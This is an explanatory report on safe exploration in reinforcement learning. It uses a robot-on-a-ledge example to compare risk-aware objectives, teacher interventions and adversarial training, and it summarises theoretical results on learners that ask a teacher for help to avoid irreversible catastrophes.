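# Teacher guidance and adversarial training for safe exploration in reinforcement learning

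## Why learning by trial and error is dangerous, and where a teacher or an adversary can act

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the *learner* (many papers say agent or student), improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. Engineers use it to control robots, play games and refine language models. The learner finds out that an action is bad mostly by taking it. In a board game this means losing a game, but a physical machine can be destroyed or injure someone nearby, and later improvement can't undo that. A *catastrophe* is an outcome that nobody can repair, or that an experimenter has declared unacceptable even once. Safe exploration is the problem of letting a learner try unfamiliar actions without causing a catastrophe.

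The learner can get help from a *teacher*, a person or program that supplies knowledge about how to act. It can also get help from an *adversary*, usually a second program that trains alongside it and makes the task harder, so that the learner drops behaviour that works only in easy conditions.

### A robot on a ledge

Suppose a small robot has to cross a ledge to reach its charger. The ledge is a grid eleven squares long and three deep, with a wall behind it and a drop in front. The robot starts at the left end of the outer row, beside the drop, and the charger is at the right end of the same row. The robot's current square is the *state*, and its four moves (left, right, towards the drop, towards the wall) are the *actions*. After every action the robot receives a *reward* of −1 for an ordinary step, which favours short routes, or −100 for a step over the edge, which also ends the run.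 A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state.

What the learner tries to make large is the total over a whole run. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the *return* as the expected value of

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1, the straight route along the edge has a return of −10. A detour through the middle row takes two more steps and has a return of −12.

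To find good routes, the learner must sometimes explore, which means trying actions other than the one it currently rates highest. A common method of *exploration* is *ε-greedy*, in which the learner picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated return. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists this method among those that make no provision for danger. On the ledge, even a learner with perfect estimates can fall. If ε is 0.1, it picks at random one time in ten, and on an outer-row square one random pick in four leads over the edge, so each decision there carries a 2.5 percent chance of a fall. Over ten such decisions, the chance is about 22 percent.

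The danger is greater at the start of training. Suppose the learner starts with an estimate of zero for every action. Each safe step loses a point, so the safe moves it has tried soon have estimates below zero, while the untried step over the edge stays at zero. That step then has the highest estimate, so the learner takes it even without random exploration. If the learner keeps a separate estimate for each square, each fall corrects only one of them, and it has to fall from all ten squares along the outer row to correct them all. A neural network may generalise from the first fall to the neighbouring squares, which reduces the number of falls but cannot bring it to zero.

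García and Fernández point out that a learner that explores at random can label a state undesirable only after visiting it, so in a high-risk environment it needs some knowledge from outside. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a related negative result.

A larger penalty can't prevent the first fall. Changing it from −100 to −1,000,000 makes no difference, because the learner receives the penalty only after the step. A larger penalty can make the learner keep further from the edge later on, but this is unreliable with neural networks. In the experiments of *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), deep Q-networks (neural networks that estimate the return of each action) kept visiting catastrophic states for as long as they kept learning, on toy problems. A network that has avoided the edge for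 a long time gets no new examples of falling, and later updates can overwrite what it learned from earlier falls. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes a learner that had mastered the video game Pong but still gave a catastrophic action a probability that varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. In the same work, a human first blocked every catastrophe for another learner, then left it with penalties alone. Its rate of catastrophes appeared to settle at a low level above zero.

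### Harm during training and harm afterwards

All these accidents happened while the learner was still learning. *Training-time safety* means how little harm occurs in that period, and *deployment safety* means how rarely the finished policy causes harm in use. The two can easily differ. Suppose the robot trains until its estimates are right, and ε is then set to zero. The finished policy walks straight along the outer row and never falls, so its deployment safety on this ledge is perfect, even though training may have wrecked dozens of robots.

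Rarely entering unsafe states in training can also make a learner less safe later. In one comparison in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), the baseline methods could ask a person to label a state only after the learner had visited it. Those learners seldom entered unsafe states during training, so they never learned to recognise them and crashed frequently in deployment. The paper's own method showed the person synthetic trajectories, which are program-generated sequences of behaviour. The resulting reward model correctly classified all the unsafe states, although the learner had visited none of them in training.

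García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning to cover safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Because of the "and/or", two methods can both count as safe reinforcement learning and have no guarantee in common, so this report labels each result from here on as training-time or deployment. For example, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) makes a training-time claim. Its learner builds a deliberately cautious estimate of how dangerous each state is, and the paper derives an upper bound on the likelihood of catastrophic failure at every iteration of training.

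A policy's safety also depends on where it is deployed. *Distribution shift* is a change in the situations a learner meets, so that they differ from its training data. The route along the outer row is harmless in still air, but outdoors, where a gust sometimes pushes the robot one square towards the drop, the same policy will eventually destroy it. Robots that learn in simulation constantly face this problem. García and Fernández observe that heavy optimisation tends to exploit the simulator's simplifications, so behaviour that worked in simulation often fails on the real robot. A learner can also cause the shift itself. If all its demonstrations keep to the middle row, it has no information about the outer row, and one random step is enough to put it there.

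### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

García and Fernández sorted the methods of their time into two branches. One changes the objective so that the quantity the learner maximises accounts for risk. The other leaves the objective alone and changes how the learner explores.

The *worst-case criterion* is the starkest change of objective, since the learner maximises the return of the worst possible outcome. García and Fernández reproduce a small example by Heger with two policies. The first has an average return of 311 + 2γ and a worst case of 44 + 2γ, while the second has an average and a worst case of 310 + 2γ. The first policy is better by 1 under the ordinary objective but worse by 266 under the worst-case criterion. The criterion's drawback is excessive caution. When Gaskett tried a worst-case learner on a grid with a cliff and random disturbances, its extreme pessimism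 did more harm than good. *Risk-sensitive* objectives are milder. They subtract from the return a weighted measure of risk, such as the return's variance or the probability of ending in an error state.

Most methods in this branch serve deployment safety. The learner has to estimate the risk before it can avoid it, and García and Fernández note that with most of these methods it keeps encountering dangerous situations until the estimate is good. They also state that many of the methods are designed to produce a safe final policy, with little regard for safety during learning.

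Within the exploration branch, some methods steer the learner by a measure of risk, which the learner must again estimate from experience. The others bring in outside knowledge, and García and Fernández distinguish three uses of it:

- **Initial knowledge.** A teacher's examples or policies set the learner's starting point, and ordinary exploration follows. The winners of the helicopter-hovering task in a 2009 competition seeded their search with copies of error-free teacher policies. The weakness lies in what comes next, when exploration carries the learner into states that the initial knowledge does not cover.
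- **A policy derived from demonstrations.** A teacher performs the task, the engineers fit a model of how the machine responds, and an algorithm computes a policy on the model before anyone runs it on the machine. The computation endangers nothing. But the quality of the demonstrations limits the result, and the policy has no good answer in a state that no demonstration reached.
- **Advice during learning.** The teacher supplies information, usually an action, while the learner explores, either when the learner asks or when the teacher sees fit. The teacher need not be an expert, and a simple controller will sometimes do. A human teacher may have to watch constantly, though, and a method that judges danger from the current state alone may call for help too late.

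García and Fernández consider initial knowledge alone insufficient to prevent accidents in later exploration. On the ledge, a robot that starts with the middle-row route still makes random moves, and two in the wrong direction take it over the edge. A teacher can still advise the robot after the first wrong move.

Since then the field has mainly adopted one change of objective, which is to add a constraint. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call this the prevalent formalism. The learner maximises its return J(π) over policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, where J_c is the expected total of a separate cost and d is a limit that the designer sets. If the cost on the ledge is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, and d is 0.01, the learner looks for the quickest policy that falls on average at most once in a hundred runs. A penalty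 inside the reward gives no such assurance, because somebody has to guess its weight. However, the constraint alone does not specify when it must hold. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations and record whether each algorithm guarantees safety during training or only once learning has converged. Their table lists 17 works in which a learner interacts with its environment under a limit on expected total cost, and only one of them has a guarantee during training. Where the limit is fixed and applies at every step with certainty, seven of eight works have one. The work of Bharadhwaj and colleagues is among the 17, and the table lists no safety guarantee for it, either during training or after convergence, although its abstract states a bound.

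Wachi and colleagues also point to *offline* learning, in which the learner trains on a fixed set of recorded data without acting. The learner therefore can't cause harm through its actions during training, though collecting the data may have been risky. The remaining risk lies in deployment.

### Four points of influence

The taxonomy groups methods by what their designers change. Methods can also be grouped by where an outsider intervenes in the running system. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) places a program between the learner and its environment, which lets a human alter the learner's actions and the states and rewards it receives without knowing how it works internally. Including the policy the learner starts with, an outsider has four places to act, all of them open to a teacher: the starting policy, the chosen action,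 the reward and the situations the learner meets.

Initial knowledge and demonstrations shape the starting policy. When the learner chooses an action, a teacher can advise it or *intervene* by blocking or replacing the action before it reaches the environment. Abel and colleagues illustrate intervention on a grid with lava pits, where the goal is worth +1 and the lava −200. When the learner picks a move into lava, the human blocks it. The learner receives the same state again with a reward of −200 or lower, so it can learn to avoid the move without entering the lava.

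A teacher can do this with only approximate knowledge of each action's return. Abel and colleagues assume a teacher whose estimate of every action's return is wrong by at most β, in a problem small enough to list every state in a table. The teacher allows an action if its estimate lies within 2β of the highest estimate in that state, and blocks it otherwise. The teacher always allows the best action, because at worst it underestimates that action by β and overestimates another by β. No allowed action can be more than 4β worse than the best one, since the 2β margin and two errors of β add up to 4β. On the ledge, a fall is at least 90 points worse than the best move from any outer-row square, so a teacher whose estimates were off by as much as 20 points everywhere would still block every fall from the first run onwards. This guarantee holds during training but covers only single actions, so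 smaller losses can still accumulate over a run.

A teacher can alter the reward to give the learner a reason to keep away from the edge before it gets there. In *potential-based shaping*, the teacher gives each state s a potential φ(s) and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If φ is −5 on the outer row and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 1, a step onto the outer row subtracts 5 from the reward and a step back adds 5. Because these changes cancel out, this shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Here the best policy is still to walk along the edge, and nothing physically prevents a fall.

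Finally, a teacher can change the situations the learner faces. The teacher can start the robot by the wall, put up a fence, or keep the learner in a simulator until its behaviour looks good enough for the real ledge.

An adversary also acts mainly on the situations the learner faces, but by making them more dangerous. Suppose it controls the wind in a game against the learner and scores a point for every fall. It learns to blow when the robot is on the outer row. The learner's estimates for those squares drop, and it shifts its route towards the wall. This narrows its exploration only indirectly, because nothing marks the edge as forbidden and the learner has to fall before its estimates change. If a gust replaces the robot's move with a push towards the drop one time in five, the chance of a fall over ten decisions on the outer row rises from 22 percent in still air to 92 percent.

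The learner falls more often during training but ends up with a policy that copes with wind, which makes it safer in deployment. This aim is close to the worst-case criterion. Kushwaha and colleagues treat robustness to disturbances as a different problem from safety under explicit constraints, though the two share some techniques. The extra falls use computing time in a simulator, but each one from a real ledge destroys a robot.

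## What has been proved about learners that can ask a teacher for help

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which a learner has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell from experience which is which. Since either action may be the good one or the ruinous one, the learner can't safely try or ignore either.

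Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a pair of worlds to show that no algorithm can avoid this problem. In the first world, action *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step, but taking action *b* even once moves the learner into a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second world, the two actions swap roles. Kosoy measures performance by *regret*, the gap between the learner's total reward and that of a reference policy, which here is the best possible policy. Over 1,000 steps, a learner that starts with *a* has no regret in the first world and a regret of about 1,000 in the second. If it chooses its first action by flipping a coin, its expected regret is about 500 in each world.

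Kosoy notes that most proofs about reinforcement learning either rely on the assumption that no mistake is fatal or allow many fatal mistakes during training. Theorists typically assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, or that it returns to the starting state after every run. Both assumptions are reasonable in a simulator, but after a real robot falls off a ledge, it can't get back to where it was or start again.

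### Exploration without a teacher

Aiming for a weaker standard than low regret doesn't make the learner safe. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter study learners that are *asymptotically optimal*, which means that in any world a computer could simulate, they end up acting as well as possible from whatever position they are then in. Even a destroyed robot meets this standard, because no policy could do better from there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that an asymptotically optimal learner ends up, with probability 1, either destroyed or *incapacitated*, meaning that it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to bring about its own destruction. For a capable machine, incapacitation implies a large loss of ability.

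The core of the proof is that an asymptotically optimal learner must keep trying every course of action in every situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it tries a course ten times in such a situation and then gives it up for good. Some simulable world matches the real one exactly up to that point, but in it the eleventh attempt brings maximal reward forever. The learner never makes that attempt, so it isn't asymptotically optimal in that world. If each attempt has even a 1 percent chance of destroying the learner, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 percent, and this falls towards zero as the attempts continue. The argument assumes that the real world never offers near-maximal reward forever, since a learner that had found such reward could stop exploring.

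One response is to give up asymptotic optimality and let the learner stop exploring when another trial no longer seems worthwhile. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The learner assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the very start has an expected value of 0.5875, on a scale where always taking the known action has a value of 0.5. After a failed trial at step 100, another trial has an expected value of at most about 0.46, so the learner stops. That seems sensible, but it limits only the later trials, and in a world with a trap the first trial may already have been fatal.

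Mentee is a learner that lets a teacher do the exploring. It hands control to the teacher more often when the expected information gain from doing so is higher. There is a proof that, in the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the teacher and its probability of deferring goes to zero. In a simple simulated world with irreversible states and a weak teacher, it outperformed both its teacher and existing asymptotically optimal learners.

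### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build the danger into the score itself. Online learning is the branch of theory that scores a learner on every step it takes while learning, so the resulting guarantees concern training-time safety. At step t the learner sees an input xₜ, which describes its situation. It either picks an action yₜ or asks the teacher, who then shows what it would do, and the learner receives the payoff of the teacher's action. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through the whole run. If π is the teacher's policy and T the number of steps, the regret is

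R_T = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, π(xₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

with both products running from t = 1 to T. Plaut and colleagues want the expected regret to go to zero as T grows, and they want the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to go to zero as well.

Regret can be much larger when it is based on the product of the payoffs rather than their average. Suppose a perfect teacher always has a payoff of 1, and the learner avoids catastrophe at each step with probability 0.999. The learner's average loss is 0.001 a step, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so its regret is about 0.63. To keep the chance of a catastrophe to 1 percent over the same run, it would need a risk per step of about 1 in 100,000.

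Ordinary online learning adds up the payoffs from each step and requires only that the average loss go to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. A learner that loses 1/√T per step meets this requirement. Over 10,000 steps, it loses 0.01 per step. If that loss is a 1% chance of catastrophe at each step, the learner's chance of surviving the run is about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

The learner in this model never observes a payoff, since in reality one sees whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. All its information about danger comes from the teacher's answers. It can't ask about every situation, though, so it needs some licence to carry an answer over from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues call this licence *local generalization*. For some constant L, and for all inputs x and x′,

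|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. In words, if the learner is in x and copies what the teacher did in x′, the extra risk is at most L times the distance between them.

The ledge example shows what L measures. Suppose the teacher takes the middle-row route and ends by stepping from the middle row towards the drop, onto the charger. If the robot copies that move from the outer-row square just before the charger, it falls. The two starting squares are diagonal neighbours, √2 apart, and the payoff drops from 1 to 0, so L must be at least 1/√2, or about 0.7 per square. Copying is then safe only over distances well below one square, so on a grid the robot can safely copy a move only on the same square. The inequality is useful when the danger rises gradually with distance, or when the learner's description of its situation separates dangerous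 cases from safe ones.

The value of these results depends on the teacher, because regret measures how far the learner's chance of survival falls short of the teacher's. If the teacher has a 0.999 chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, a learner with zero regret has the same 63 percent chance of catastrophe over 1,000 steps as the teacher. Over longer runs such a teacher is almost certain to fail, so low regret becomes trivial to achieve. Plaut and colleagues accept this limitation. They argue that a high-stakes application should have a teacher who is almost always safe, and that where no such teacher exists it may be better to avoid the application.

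### Why a few questions may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's number of questions grows more slowly than T, its worst-case expected regret goes to 1 as T grows, even with a perfect teacher and local generalization. A regret of 1 means that the teacher always avoids catastrophe and the learner is virtually certain to cause one. The result holds even if the learner knows L and the whole sequence of inputs in advance.

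The proof uses two actions and inputs drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. Plaut and colleagues divide the interval into many equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe, while the other's payoff falls from 1 at the borders to slightly below 1 in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the borders, knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the learner identify it in the next. The learner has to ask in every section, and if there are many more sections than questions, it has to guess in most of them.

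In a run of a million steps with 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections contain no question, so the learner guesses on about 900,000 steps and guesses wrong on about 450,000. Each wrong guess has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average. The expected number of catastrophes is therefore about 11, and the chance of finishing the run without one is about 1 in 77,000.

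The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of steps, T. With as many sections as steps, each wrong guess would do so little harm that the learner's chance of survival would stay at or above e^(−L/2), however long the run. Plaut and colleagues can always choose a number in between because the number of questions grows more slowly than T.

### When asking is enough

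The impossible case depends on a teacher whose policy can be arbitrarily complex. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity, under one of two technical definitions.

Suppose the teacher keeps the robot by the wall when the wind speed exceeds some threshold, and otherwise sends it along the middle row. The class contains one policy for every possible threshold. The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every combination of actions. This class has VC dimension 1, because its policies can produce either action at a single wind speed, but given two speeds, none of them keeps the robot by the wall at the lower speed and sends it along the middle row at the higher one.

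*Littlestone dimension* measures the same richness when an opponent chooses each input after seeing what the learner has done so far. It is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible learner while some policy in the class still fits all the answers. It is infinite for thresholds, because the opponent can keep picking a wind speed halfway between the highest known to be calm enough and the lowest known to be too strong, declaring the learner's guess wrong, and repeating this in the half that remains.

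A finite Littlestone dimension therefore lets the learner cope with inputs chosen in the most hostile way. A finite VC dimension is a weaker requirement, but it has been proved sufficient only for *smoothed* inputs, where the opponent chooses a probability distribution and each input is drawn at random from it. The distribution can't give any set of inputs more than 1/σ times its probability under a uniform distribution, where σ is a number between 0 and 1. This prevents the halving trick because the opponent can no longer deliberately place inputs in an ever-narrower gap. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a finite VC dimension is enough when the inputs are fully hostile.

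Under either condition, their algorithm works as follows, with n the number of dimensions of the input and ε a small number that depends on the length of the run:

1. Replace the class of possible teacher policies with a finite set that approximates it, and give every policy in the set the same weight.
2. At each step, ask the teacher with probability 1/√(εT). After an answer, lower the weight of the policies that would have acted differently.
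3. Choose a policy. After a question at step 2, this is one that agrees with the answer as well as any. Otherwise, draw one at random in proportion to the weights. Look up the action it proposes.
4. Among the inputs on record for which the teacher chose that same action, find the nearest. If it is further away than ε^(1/n), or if there is none, ask the teacher, follow the answer and add it to the record. Otherwise take the proposed action.

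Steps 2 and 3 limit how many mistakes the learner makes, using a version of Hedge, a standard method for learning from a set of candidate rules. Step 4 limits the added risk from each mistake. If the learner takes a wrong action, the teacher took that same action at an input within a distance of ε^(1/n), so by local generalization the added risk is at most Lε^(1/n). Practical rules for when to ask often work similarly, comparing some measure of unfamiliarity with a threshold.

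Plaut and colleagues prove that, with ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)), the expected regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T, while the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both the regret and the number of questions per time step therefore go to zero as T grows. Since the learner never uses payoffs, the bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization.

Without local generalization, a single departure from the teacher could have a payoff of 0, so the learner would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that doing so is impossible in general, even with a finite VC dimension and smoothed inputs.

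The first step of the algorithm is also a serious obstacle in practice. For a class of VC dimension d, the finite set can contain up to (41/ε)^d policies. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 10³⁶, and the algorithm has to keep a weight for each of them. The algorithm must also be given the class, which is easy for the wind thresholds, but nobody can write down a class that is certain to contain the policy of a surgeon or an experienced driver and is still small enough to learn.

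### Earning reward where mistakes are permanent

A robot that stays by the wall forever is safe but does nothing useful. Plaut and colleagues (2025) therefore bring back ordinary rewards, in a decision process where actions can have permanent effects and nobody resets the learner. They define regret as the teacher's expected total reward minus the learner's, when both start from the same state and each continues from wherever its own actions lead. If the teacher ends up in a permanently good state and the learner in a permanently bad one, the regret grows at every later step.

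They get there by three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

Plaut and colleagues start with an algorithm that sees the correct action after every step, in a setting where no mistake is permanent. To reduce the number of questions, they have it ask at random, with probability k/T per step, and learn only from the steps where it asks. It then asks k questions on average over T steps, and its bound on mistakes grows by a factor of about T/k.

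The second reduction adds the distance test to any algorithm that makes few mistakes. The learner follows that algorithm in familiar states and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. The combination avoids catastrophe, so Hedge is no longer essential.

The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that it also earns nearly as much reward as the teacher. The proof splits the regret into a part from reaching worse states than the teacher would have reached and a part from choosing worse actions in the states the learner does reach. Plaut and colleagues treat the probabilities of moving between states as the payoffs in the earlier catastrophe model. A learner that keeps its total regret in that model close to zero can't drift far from the states the teacher would have visited. The regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe model.

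Both the regret and the number of questions then grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms and constants. The learner asks roughly k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions at random, which leaves about T/k = T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes. The distance threshold is T^(−1/(n+1)), and the loss from each mistake is at most L times that threshold. The total loss from mistakes is therefore at most about L·T^(−1/(2n+2)), which the third reduction multiplies by about T, giving the exponent (2n+1)/(2n+2) for the regret.

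An exponent below 1 means that the average regret per step goes to zero. How fast it does so depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions of the state. These figures leave out constants and logarithms:

| Dimensions n | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Factor by which the run must lengthen to halve the average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 32,000 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 100,000 | 64 |
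| 10 | 0.955 | 534,000 | 4.2 million |
| 100 | 0.995 | 934,000 | 6 × 10⁶⁰ |

The teacher's answers must cover the space of states, and the number of answers this takes grows exponentially with the dimension. A position on the ledge has two dimensions. A learner controlling a robot arm with ten joint angles would ask for help on more than half of its first million steps, and at a hundred dimensions it would hardly learn to act alone. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded data could greatly reduce how much help the learner needs.

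They also list the need for perfect distances as a limit of the work. The learner needs the correct distance to the nearest recorded state under a description of states that makes local generalization hold, though it doesn't need to know the description itself. They give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If the cancer risk jumps at 3 mm, a good description would place these two spots far apart. Computing such distances amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. Mistaking a new situation for a familiar one is particularly dangerous, because the learner then doesn't ask for help.

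The smoothness condition is a further restriction when states depend on actions. If a machine is nearly deterministic, almost all the probability of the next state falls on one point, which generally violates the condition. The guarantee then has to rely on the stricter condition on Littlestone dimension.

### Learners that can surpass the teacher

The learner in the 2025 paper uses only the teacher's actions, not rewards, so it has no basis for improving on the teacher. Kosoy's learner can improve on the teacher, but only in a much smaller world with a finite number of states and actions. Kosoy also assumes a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes both how the world responds to actions and how the teacher behaves.

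The teacher, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it must take a long-run optimal action with at least some small probability ε. (This ε is unrelated to the distance threshold above.) A teacher who picks at random among the safe moves on the ledge would qualify, even if it took a long time to reach the charger.

The learner starts with equal belief in all N hypotheses, updates its beliefs on new evidence, and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a small threshold. At intervals it draws one hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the teacher would have some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the learner takes the action, which is safe under all of them because the teacher never takes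 a ruinous action. Otherwise it delegates the step to the teacher and observes the teacher's action. Safety holds with high probability rather than certainty, because the learner could discard the true hypothesis.

Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy on a scale from 0 to 1, and proves that it goes to zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The regret bound is proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows only in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). A learner that always delegated to the wandering teacher would have constant regret, so Kosoy's learner outperforms the teacher when γ is close enough to 1.

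The bound depends heavily on the number of hypotheses, N, though. It contains the factor N⁶ inside a fourth root, so with ten times as many hypotheses, 1 − γ must be about a million times smaller to give the same bound. Ten yes-or-no uncertainties about the world already make 1,024 hypotheses. The proof also assumes that anything the teacher might do is safe, so it no longer applies if the teacher makes a fatal mistake even once in a million steps. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, such a mistake only lowers the standard that the learner has to match.

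Maillard and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, also start from the fact that regret must grow in proportion to time when some mistakes are permanent, and they let the learner request outside information. The learner receives *roll-outs*, which are sample continuations from its current state, so the teacher provides information about consequences, whereas Kosoy's advisor provides actions. Their work needs a finite state space, as Kosoy's does, and Plaut and colleagues (2025) note that its regret bound grows linearly with the number of states. Given enough time, a learner could visit and ask about every state, which isn't possible in a world where the same state never comes up twice.

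The bound of Maillard and colleagues also depends on how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut and colleagues point out that in the worst case this makes both the regret and the number of roll-outs grow in proportion to T. The guarantee is therefore weakest when a single action can be catastrophic, which is the situation that motivated it.

### The pessimistic learner

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops both the finite list of states and the measure of similarity. Its learner has a possibly infinite collection of *world-models*, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow any history of actions. The learner weights each model by its probability given the evidence so far, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

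To choose an action, the learner sorts the models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a number β between 0 and 1. Call this set M. It then picks the policy π that maximises

min V(π, ν) over all models ν in M

where V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of following π if model ν is true. This is a *max-min* rule, since the learner takes the worst value of each policy and chooses the policy whose worst value is highest. The parameter β sets how pessimistic it is.

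Suppose there are three models with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A risky action is worth 0.9 under the first, 0.8 under the second and 0 under the third, while a safe action is worth 0.6 under all of them. The risky action's weighted average is 0.78, so a learner like Mentee, which maximises this average when it acts for itself, would take it. With β = 0.8, the pessimistic learner needs the top two models, whose weights add up to 0.9. The risky action's worst value under these two is 0.8, which is higher than the safe action's 0.6, so the pessimistic learner also takes the risk. With β = 0.95, it needs the third model too, which lowers the risky action's worst value to 0, so the learner chooses the safe action.

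Cohen and Hutter remark that such a learner looks as though it believes an adversary in its environment picks the least favourable model from the set. This adversary exists only in the calculation, whereas trained adversaries disturb a learner in simulation. Unlike the older worst-case criterion, which did more harm than good on Gaskett's cliff grid, the rule considers only likely models. A model in which the charger explodes on contact therefore has little influence unless the evidence makes it likely enough.

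A learner this cautious would rarely discover anything, so Cohen and Hutter add a teacher and a rule for deferring to it. At each step the learner randomly draws one world-model and one model of how the teacher behaves, both according to their weights. It calculates what the teacher's policy would earn if both models were correct, and defers to the teacher if this exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin. It also defers whenever its pessimistic value is zero, because it then has no policy that is acceptable under every model in the set.

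In the example with β = 0.95, the pessimistic value is 0.6. Suppose the learner is sure that the teacher would take the risky action. Suppose also that the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. If the learner draws the first model, the teacher looks better by 0.3, which exceeds the margin 15 percent of the time. If it draws the second, the teacher looks better by 0.2, which exceeds the margin 10 percent of the time. If it draws the third, it never asks. Overall, the learner defers on 12 percent of such steps. If the teacher takes the risky action and nothing bad happens, the third model loses weight. Once that model drops out of the set, the learner takes the action by itself.

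Their main safety theorem concerns *unprecedented events*, meaning events that have never happened before. For any such event that a computer could recognise within certain limits of time and memory, the probability that the learner itself ever causes it for the first time goes to zero as β approaches 1. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, which is a large advantage over methods that need a list of forbidden outcomes. The guarantee covers the learner's whole lifetime, including all of training.

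The proof uses a copy of the true world-model, changed so that the reward is zero forever after the event. Until the event happens, the copy and the original make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. If β is close enough to 1, the copy remains in the set M. Any action that would trigger the event then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the learner picks another action or defers to the teacher.

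Cohen and Hutter bound the probability of failure by (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the initial weight of the true model and c is the copy's weight divided by w. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, a bound of 1 percent requires β to be 0.9999999. A learner that pessimistic takes a huge range of bad possibilities seriously, so it will defer to the teacher a great deal at first. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the teacher act alone initially, which raises the weight of the true model before the learner takes over.

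The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a learner that probably never causes anything unprecedented also probably never makes a beneficial discovery before the teacher does. It can still improve on the teacher with familiar actions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the teacher flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and another with reward 1/2. For every value of β, the learner ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. More generally, they prove that the learner's value eventually at least matches the teacher's and that the probability of deferring to the teacher goes to zero.

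This comparison starts from whatever history the learner has produced, so a learner that has already ruined its prospects only has to do as well as the teacher would from the same position. For this reason, the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues classes such results with those that define regret relative to prior errors. The performance result therefore gives no protection against catastrophe, and all of that protection has to come from the theorem on unprecedented events.

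That theorem has a gap too, because the learner can bring about nearly all of an unprecedented event as long as the teacher takes the last step. In the coin-flip example, suppose an observer watches the actions and tests whether they come from a fair coin. The event is the observer becoming 99 percent certain that they don't, which Cohen and Hutter show happens with probability 1 whatever β is. If the test is simple enough for the theorem to cover, then with β close to 1 the flip that makes the observer this certain is very probably one of the teacher's own. The gap hardly matters for a fall from the ledge, since a competent teacher won't take the last step. It matters more for harm that builds up gradually, where the last step looks like all the others.

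Cohen and Hutter argue for asking a teacher rather than relying on one who intervenes unasked. A person may never carry out some long, dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger when a machine begins it. A learner that hesitates before anything new doesn't depend on the teacher to spot the danger.

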